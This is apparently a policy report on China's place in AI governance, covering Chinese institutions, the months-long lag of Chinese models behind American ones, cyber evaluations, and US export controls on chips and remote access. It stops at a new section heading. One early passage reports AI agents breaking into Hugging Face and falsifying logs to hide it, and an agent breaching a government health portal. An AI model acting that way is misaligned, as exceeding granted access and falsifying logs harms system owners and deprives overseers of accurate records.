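# China and AI governance strategy: talent, competition and cooperation

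## Why does AI governance strategy have to take account of China?

AI governance is the attempt to set rules for who may build artificial intelligence, who tests it, and who may use it and for what. Much of this effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts firms from the two countries "far and away" ahead of the rest of the world. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, judges that the Chinese firms trail the American ones but are close enough to believe they can catch up.

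The Chinese government has authority over companies that build their own AI models, while most other governments can only regulate how people use models built elsewhere. A plan for governing frontier AI therefore rests on an assumption about China, even if it never mentions the country.

### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A national rule applies to developers in one country, but their systems can cause harm in others, as two incidents from 2026 show. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that take actions on computers without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The agents were built on models from the American company OpenAI. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both as examples of events that the US and Chinese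 governments might want to warn each other about. Neither involved a Chinese model, so Chinese officials have as much reason to worry about American testing practices as American officials have to worry about Chinese ones. If a hospital network goes down, the government affected may also be unable to tell whether the cause was a runaway agent or a deliberate attack.

The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review whose advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction and discusses cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use.

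Malicious use is the clearest example of why a rule in one country can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. If American law made such safeguards compulsory, a foreign developer could still reach the same level of ability later and publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users could then remove any safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. The American rule would have delayed the risk for a period that depends largely on the capability lag, the time between one group of developers reaching a level of performance and another group matching it.

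In Washington, the argument that carries more weight is that Chinese developers will not slow down if American developers do. President Donald Trump said on 13 September 2026 that he worried about losing America's edge over China and that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to ABC7's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two months later he told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he added that he did not mind guardrails, so long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position".

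People who make such remarks reason roughly that advanced AI promises so much economic and military value that no government would give it up alone, and that no outside body can force a large country to stop. They conclude that a pause by one side would hand the lead to the other without reducing the danger.

Trump's supporting claim that China has no guardrails is wrong. Binding Chinese rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of dispatches from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese developers already regard their constraints as burdensome. A narrower claim about catastrophic misuse would be easier to defend, since the dispatches describe regulators who give it little attention and concentrate on information security and political content.

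One objection to the claim that slowing down is futile is that a slowdown in the United States alone would slow China too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would happen partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work from. They can use these models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The strength of the objection depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. If Chinese developers could advance nearly as fast without them, a US slowdown would mostly let China catch up. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks that starting at home may be better.

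Another worry is that fear of a rival can cause the behavior it predicts. In this race dynamic, each side cuts safety effort because it expects the other to get ahead, then points to the other's haste to justify its own.

The United States has meanwhile tried to widen the gap through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, technology or services abroad. They mainly target compute, the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Since November 2026 the controls have also covered remote access, in which a customer rents controlled chips in a data centre in another country instead of importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant shift, because the responsible agency had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. A longer lead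 might give American developers time to be careful. But the controls also strain diplomacy. The people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai named export controls and blacklists of Chinese firms, ahead of tariffs, as their main grievance.

Positions on AI governance strategy depend on people's views of China's AI capabilities, its aims, and what agreements other countries can reach with it. Someone who thinks Chinese developers are years behind can favour a long American pause without any treaty. Someone who thinks they are months behind, and that their government is racing, will see the same pause as surrender, but might accept an agreement to slow down if both governments could verify it.

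### Who decides what in China

The Communist Party stands above the state, and its leaders set the direction that ministries follow. Below them, authority over AI is divided.

| Body | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| Party leadership: Xi Jinping, the Politburo, party commissions | Sets overall aims; the State Council (the cabinet) turns them into national plans |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Leads on binding rules for AI services offered to the public, especially on content |
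| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Runs China's export controls and responds to foreign ones |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The state planner; steers investment, including in data centres and energy |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts diplomacy and promotes China's proposals for global AI governance |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
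| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | A state think tank under the industry ministry; tests models and advises on policy |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network of existing institutions; China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes |

The last three bodies in the table cannot by themselves order a company to stop training a model, though regulators draw on TC260's standards when they review AI services. An understanding with CnAISDA would give a foreign safety institute a link to well-connected experts, but the institute would still need the CAC or the party leadership for anything binding.

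Individual senior officials also conduct China's foreign policy on AI. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed for China in July 2026 when 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed and hosts in Shanghai. Vice Premier He Lifeng handles the trade talks with Washington, in which chips and critical minerals come up.

Provinces and cities have their own reasons to promote AI, because local leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Graylin and colleagues describe local governments that offer companies office space, some compute and, most valuable of all, access to these leaders. The interests of Chinese AI companies and the Chinese state overlap but are not the same. For example, central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but firms that hope to sell abroad often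 resist because state ownership can be a liability there.

Seven developers come up most often. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund, and Graylin and colleagues describe it as now partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Two are younger specialist companies from Beijing: Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes GLM. The other four are large technology groups with other sources of income. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao; Tencent, which runs the WeChat app, makes Hunyuan; and Xiaomi, which sells phones and cars, makes MiMo. The field has shrunk quickly. More than 100 models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and far fewer a year later.

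### Who deals with China on the American side

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", a term that elsewhere means a machine far beyond human ability. The phrase now appears in the official names of rules and talks about ordinary AI chips and models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken publicly for the administration about its AI dialogue with China. He said on 10 November 2026 that the dialogue is meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our ..." (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, deal with He Lifeng, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio deals with Wang Yi (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Congress can complicate the administration's approach through hearings and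 investigations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for export controls. Unusually, in its notice of the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) attributes the writing and direction of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. WilmerHale, a law firm, reads the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. The Treasury, whose head promotes the AI dialogue, therefore also helped to write the newest restriction on Chinese access to chips. Within days, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) threatened countermeasures.

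Diplomats sort such contacts into tracks, with Track 1 meaning talks between governments. Track 2 means talks between experts without official authority, who can explore ideas that officials cannot yet endorse. Track 1.5 mixes the two. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), the New York organisation that hosted Bessent's speech, runs Track 2 dialogues and holds public discussions such as *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

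### Main dates, 2017 to 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the date the remote-access rule took effect.

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan.
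- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- August 2023: China's interim measures on generative AI take effect.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions present CnAISDA in Paris.
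- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement that founds WAICO.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: The American rule on remote access takes effect; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

### How to read the evidence

Official Chinese texts are often vague. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The texts can also be hard to translate. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a call for "AI safety" may refer to runaway systems, censorship or both, and official English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese originals. Writing by Chinese experts is not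 government policy. For example, two groups of scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, but neither draft is a government bill.

Much of the news relies on unnamed sources, whose accounts can contradict what people say openly. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. At about the same time, the heads of Chinese AI companies told visitors to the Shanghai conference that they felt no government pressure to stop releasing open weights. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the companies may not have known yet, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the measure under discussion may have been narrower than a general end to open releases. Their own dispatches also rely heavily on conversations with unnamed people, so they call for similar care.

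## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Researchers infer the lag by running models from both countries on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and converting the difference in scores into months. The result depends on which benchmarks they pick and how they do the conversion.

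### Turning scores into months

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when an American model first matched or beat a Chinese model's score, then count the time between the two releases. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave it 151.60 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.45, so the lag is five months.

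Five months is a low estimate, because Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.6 rather than matching it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6, at 150.00, and counting from its release in August 2025 gives a gap of more than eight months. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models arrive in jumps and rarely tie, so an analyst has to count from the next model up, count from the next model down, or fit a smooth line. A straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 in late September 2025, nearly seven months before Kimi K2.6 came out. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both GPT-5 and the much stronger GPT-5.5.

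A lag calculated on launch day also grows until the next Chinese release, and it can hide a large difference in ability if the frontier has just jumped. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that it had matched GPT-5.4 from only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

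### The main estimates

Epoch AI has directly compared American and Chinese models, using data up to December 2025. Every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch's better-known figure of four months comes from a different comparison, between open-weight models and closed ones, which users can access only through the developer (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so the result is a reasonable guide to China's position, but it covers only the months since January 2026. The comparison also found an average gap of 8 index points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

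The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found that it performed much like GPT-5.

CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It models the chance that the model solves the task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test, scored 1,260. Those scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves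 half the time.

The gap between the two models varied widely by subject. On three sets of competition mathematics, their scores were within about three percentage points of each other. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, a private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46 and 79 percent respectively.

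DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. CAISI is not neutral, since NIST, its parent agency, lists assessing "adversary AI systems" among CAISI's tasks. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking ability. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

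AISI also ran both models on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack on their own. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

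AISI's overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking, and says the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

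### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In the second half of 2026, new Chinese models typically launched with scores near the top of public rankings, and commentators announced that the gap with American models had closed. Outside testers then found that the Chinese models lagged by several months on harder or less familiar tasks.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and said its coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two recent Anthropic models. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

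CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is less flattering. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. On PortBench it scored 42 percent, far below even Opus 4.6, a February model older than both models Z.ai had compared it with. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, though it had more trouble writing a working attack than finding flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

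Kimi K3 caused more alarm when Moonshot launched it on 16 July. Axios wrote that it had "erased America's AI lead", a claim that Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes and disputes. Moonshot itself wrote in its announcement, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 465*, that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well short of the American leaders:

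| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaws on which the model gained full control to run its own code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They ran only a few tests and based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Still, K3 completed one full attack. Transformer had argued at the launch that K3 probably lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

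GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model matched the top open-weight model in independent testing and scored a few points below the leading closed ones. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity as of October. Later that month, Epoch reported that despite this lag, the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

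The most recent composite scores date from late November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). This 18-point gap is not comparable with the nine-point gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, because Artificial Analysis has since changed how it calculates the index.

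### Why careful estimates still disagree

A model's scores on public benchmarks can be inflated, either because its developer tuned it for them or because the questions leaked into its training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. This is consistent with V4 Pro's results, where the model appeared two months behind the frontier on DeepSeek's choice of tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. American developers have the same incentive to tune for public tests, but the private results show that the effect has been larger for open models.

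Private tests can instead underestimate Chinese models. Testers often run the models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured copy may perform worse than the developer's own. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on its own rented servers and checked them against the developers' published scores. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

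Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 for benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere, and suggests that open-weight models in general generalise less well to unfamiliar work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, so his impression alone is weak evidence. AISI's tests give his view some support, because GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attacks than on the short tasks. But AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

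All of these comparisons depend on release dates, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* relays Epoch's caution that closed developers keep their most advanced models out of public comparisons, so the true gap is probably larger. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured one therefore depends on which side holds its models back for longer, and outsiders have little evidence on that.

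Benchmarks measure how well a model works, but not how many copies a country can run. Chinese models are often cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If a task needs thousands of agents working at once, the United States could be much further ahead than a six-month lag suggests.

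### Is the gap closing?

The case that the gap is closing often rests on percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

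These percentages are a poor measure of how far behind Chinese models are in time. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was less than 4 percent below the best American model available when it came out. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was only 20 percent below that same American model, though it is clearly not nearly level with the models of 2026. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy, as happened with the mathematics scores in CAISI's evaluations.

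Stanford's report says that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but in Epoch's data no Chinese model led at any point up to December 2025. Both can be true only if they refer to different measures. Epoch's index is the better guide to general ability because it draws on a broad range of tests.

AISI's finding is stronger evidence of narrowing, because AISI used the same kind of test over time and reported the result in months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Customers may choose a model that is good enough for their work even if a better one exists. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues against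 judging China by one company, because several Chinese companies are able to produce the country's best model.

The estimates in months mostly look stable:

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data for 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | about 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
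| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The rows use different tests and models, so their order does not show a trend. When Epoch repeated a comparison, the lag between open and closed models had risen slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed, but that may not have lasted either. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the two organisations use different tests. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown a lag, even as American commentators have repeatedly announced that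 China is catching up.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese models trail the American frontier by roughly six or seven months in general ability, a lag that has not clearly shrunk since 2023. The difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same. Epoch found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have advanced more than twice as fast as other models, so seven months of progress now represents a larger gain in ability than it used to.

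Some analysts expect the lag to grow. Ahmed reports a view that it may reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is now six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not closely follow American ones.

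## What have chip controls done to Chinese AI?

American export controls have made computing power scarce for Chinese AI developers, but the best of them have stayed within about seven months of the frontier, partly because, until November 2026, they could rent chips abroad that they could not import. The United States is now closing that route, so the controls may hold Chinese developers back more in 2027 than they have so far.

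### How a chip shortage is meant to slow progress

Supporters of the controls expect a developer with fewer advanced chips to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, and so to improve its models more slowly. The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the run. A company that loses half its chips therefore needs twice as long to train the same model. Moonshot has warned of about that much delay, saying that the loss of overseas compute could stretch its major release cycle from six months to more than a year, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

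In practice, fewer chips do not lead so directly to worse models, because training one frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) discusses the work of Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher who accepts that China can keep building competitive individual models for this reason. A shortage may do more damage by limiting how many companies can compete, how many ideas their researchers can try, and how many customers they can serve at once, which benchmarks do not measure.

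### The rules from 2022 to the H200

On 7 October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, but not of older kinds of chip. Its stated aims, quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), were to hold back Chinese weapons and military decision-making and to prevent human rights abuses.

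The 2022 rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, lowered that speed and sold the slower versions to China. A year later BIS replaced the speed test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that BIS extended the licence requirements to 43 countries because buyers were routing chips through third countries. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20.

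The next rules targeted China's ability to make its own chips. In December 2024 BIS added controls on more manufacturing equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In January 2025 it required foundries, which manufacture chips designed by others, to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise.

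The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened chip controls. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for worldwide chip licensing. On the same day it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China that April, but it reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Sun observes that this treats export controls as a way to set a price.

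Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits to Chinese buyers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* mentions a reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer on H200 licences, but notes that no cap applied to renting, even for Blackwell chips. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent better chips in Malaysia than it could buy for a data centre at home.

### The rule against renting

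BIS announced its remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, filed the text the next day and put it into force on 19 November. According to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), the rule came shortly after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a personal relationship that had raised security concerns in Washington.

The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers chips bound for foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale. The seller needs a licence if it knows the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A single chip's TPP, or total processing performance, is twice its maximum number of multiply-and-add operations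 per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips. An Nvidia H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 of the newer B200s. Either would be a small cluster by current standards. DeepSeek used 2,048 weaker chips from the H100's generation to train its V3 model in 2024. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule counts the combined chips of data centres that share work over a network.

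Chip sellers have to collect evidence about their customers' customers. If a data centre refuses to say whom it serves, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide on licences case by case, so some renting may continue.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exemption. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

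BIS may have trouble defending part of its position in court. It now claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. Few people in the industry read the ban that way. BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law to do what it has now done by regulation.

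### How large is the compute gap?

All published estimates give the United States a large lead in compute, but they differ by a factor of ten because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Heim, cited by Sun | Total computing capacity | about 10 times |
| 80,000 Hours | Total AI computing power | about 16 times |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Output in 2026, United States and Huawei | 43 to 111 times |
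| Feith | Best Nvidia chip and best Huawei chip | 5 to 8 times |

The third row comes from congressional testimony in June 2026 by David Feith, a former US official at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. This ratio is much higher than the ratios for total capacity because China also has Nvidia chips that it bought, smuggled or stockpiled over several years. The ratio excludes every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei and includes American output that goes to buyers in other countries.

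Feith wants tighter controls, and his numbers suit his argument. But the upper end of the range for Huawei is more than twice the lower end, which suggests that outsiders know little about Chinese factories. Feith also said that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that the gap between the two companies' best chips could widen to 17 times by 2027.

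### Efficiency and Chinese-made chips

Developers short of chips have a strong reason to get more out of each one. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many specialised parts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them at a time, so it needs far less computation than a conventional model of the same size. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, a figure that excludes earlier experiments. Efficiency helps a company keep up with American developers but is a poor way to overtake them, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and they can apply those methods to many more chips.

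Chinese-made chips are the government's preferred answer to the controls. Sun describes city programmes that refund part of a company's computing bill, with a larger refund for domestic chips. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone refunds 40 percent for domestic chips and 30 percent for others.

Even with that discount, the largest companies did not give up Nvidia. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, over $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, one of Reuters' unnamed sources said. Since the November rule, it has considered moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, including Huawei and Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself. None of the three has settled the amounts, because they do not yet know how strictly Washington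 will enforce the rule.

Chinese AI companies may struggle to find enough chips to buy. AsiaOne reports that Chinese factories cannot meet demand and that SMIC, the country's leading foundry, has faced limits on expanding its output. Some Chinese designers had used TSMC in Taiwan, the world's leading foundry, but the November rule removed the exemption that let them do so without individual licences. TSMC has since suspended some of their advanced orders and steered the designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old and of little use for competitive AI chips.

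Chinese companies have bought few H200s despite this shortage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" while China tried to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind in that effort (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

If he is right, permission to sell has so far added little to China's compute, though it could have added a lot. Measured by TPP, 75,000 H200s are equivalent to about 22,000 B300s, so three companies buying up to the reported cap would have gained more computing power than the low estimate of Huawei's output for the year.

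Bessent gave no figures, though, and weak orders for one chip are poor evidence that China no longer wants American hardware. Tencent's planned budget suggests the opposite. When companies could rent Blackwell chips abroad, they had less reason to pay a surcharge for the older H200. Chinese officials had also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's China-specific chips in 2025, according to press reports, so a company's orders may not reflect what its engineers want. And by the time Bessent spoke, Nvidia had said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China. H200 orders would be better evidence of demand once Chinese companies can no longer rent something better, provided Nvidia is willing to sell.

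### Rented and smuggled chips

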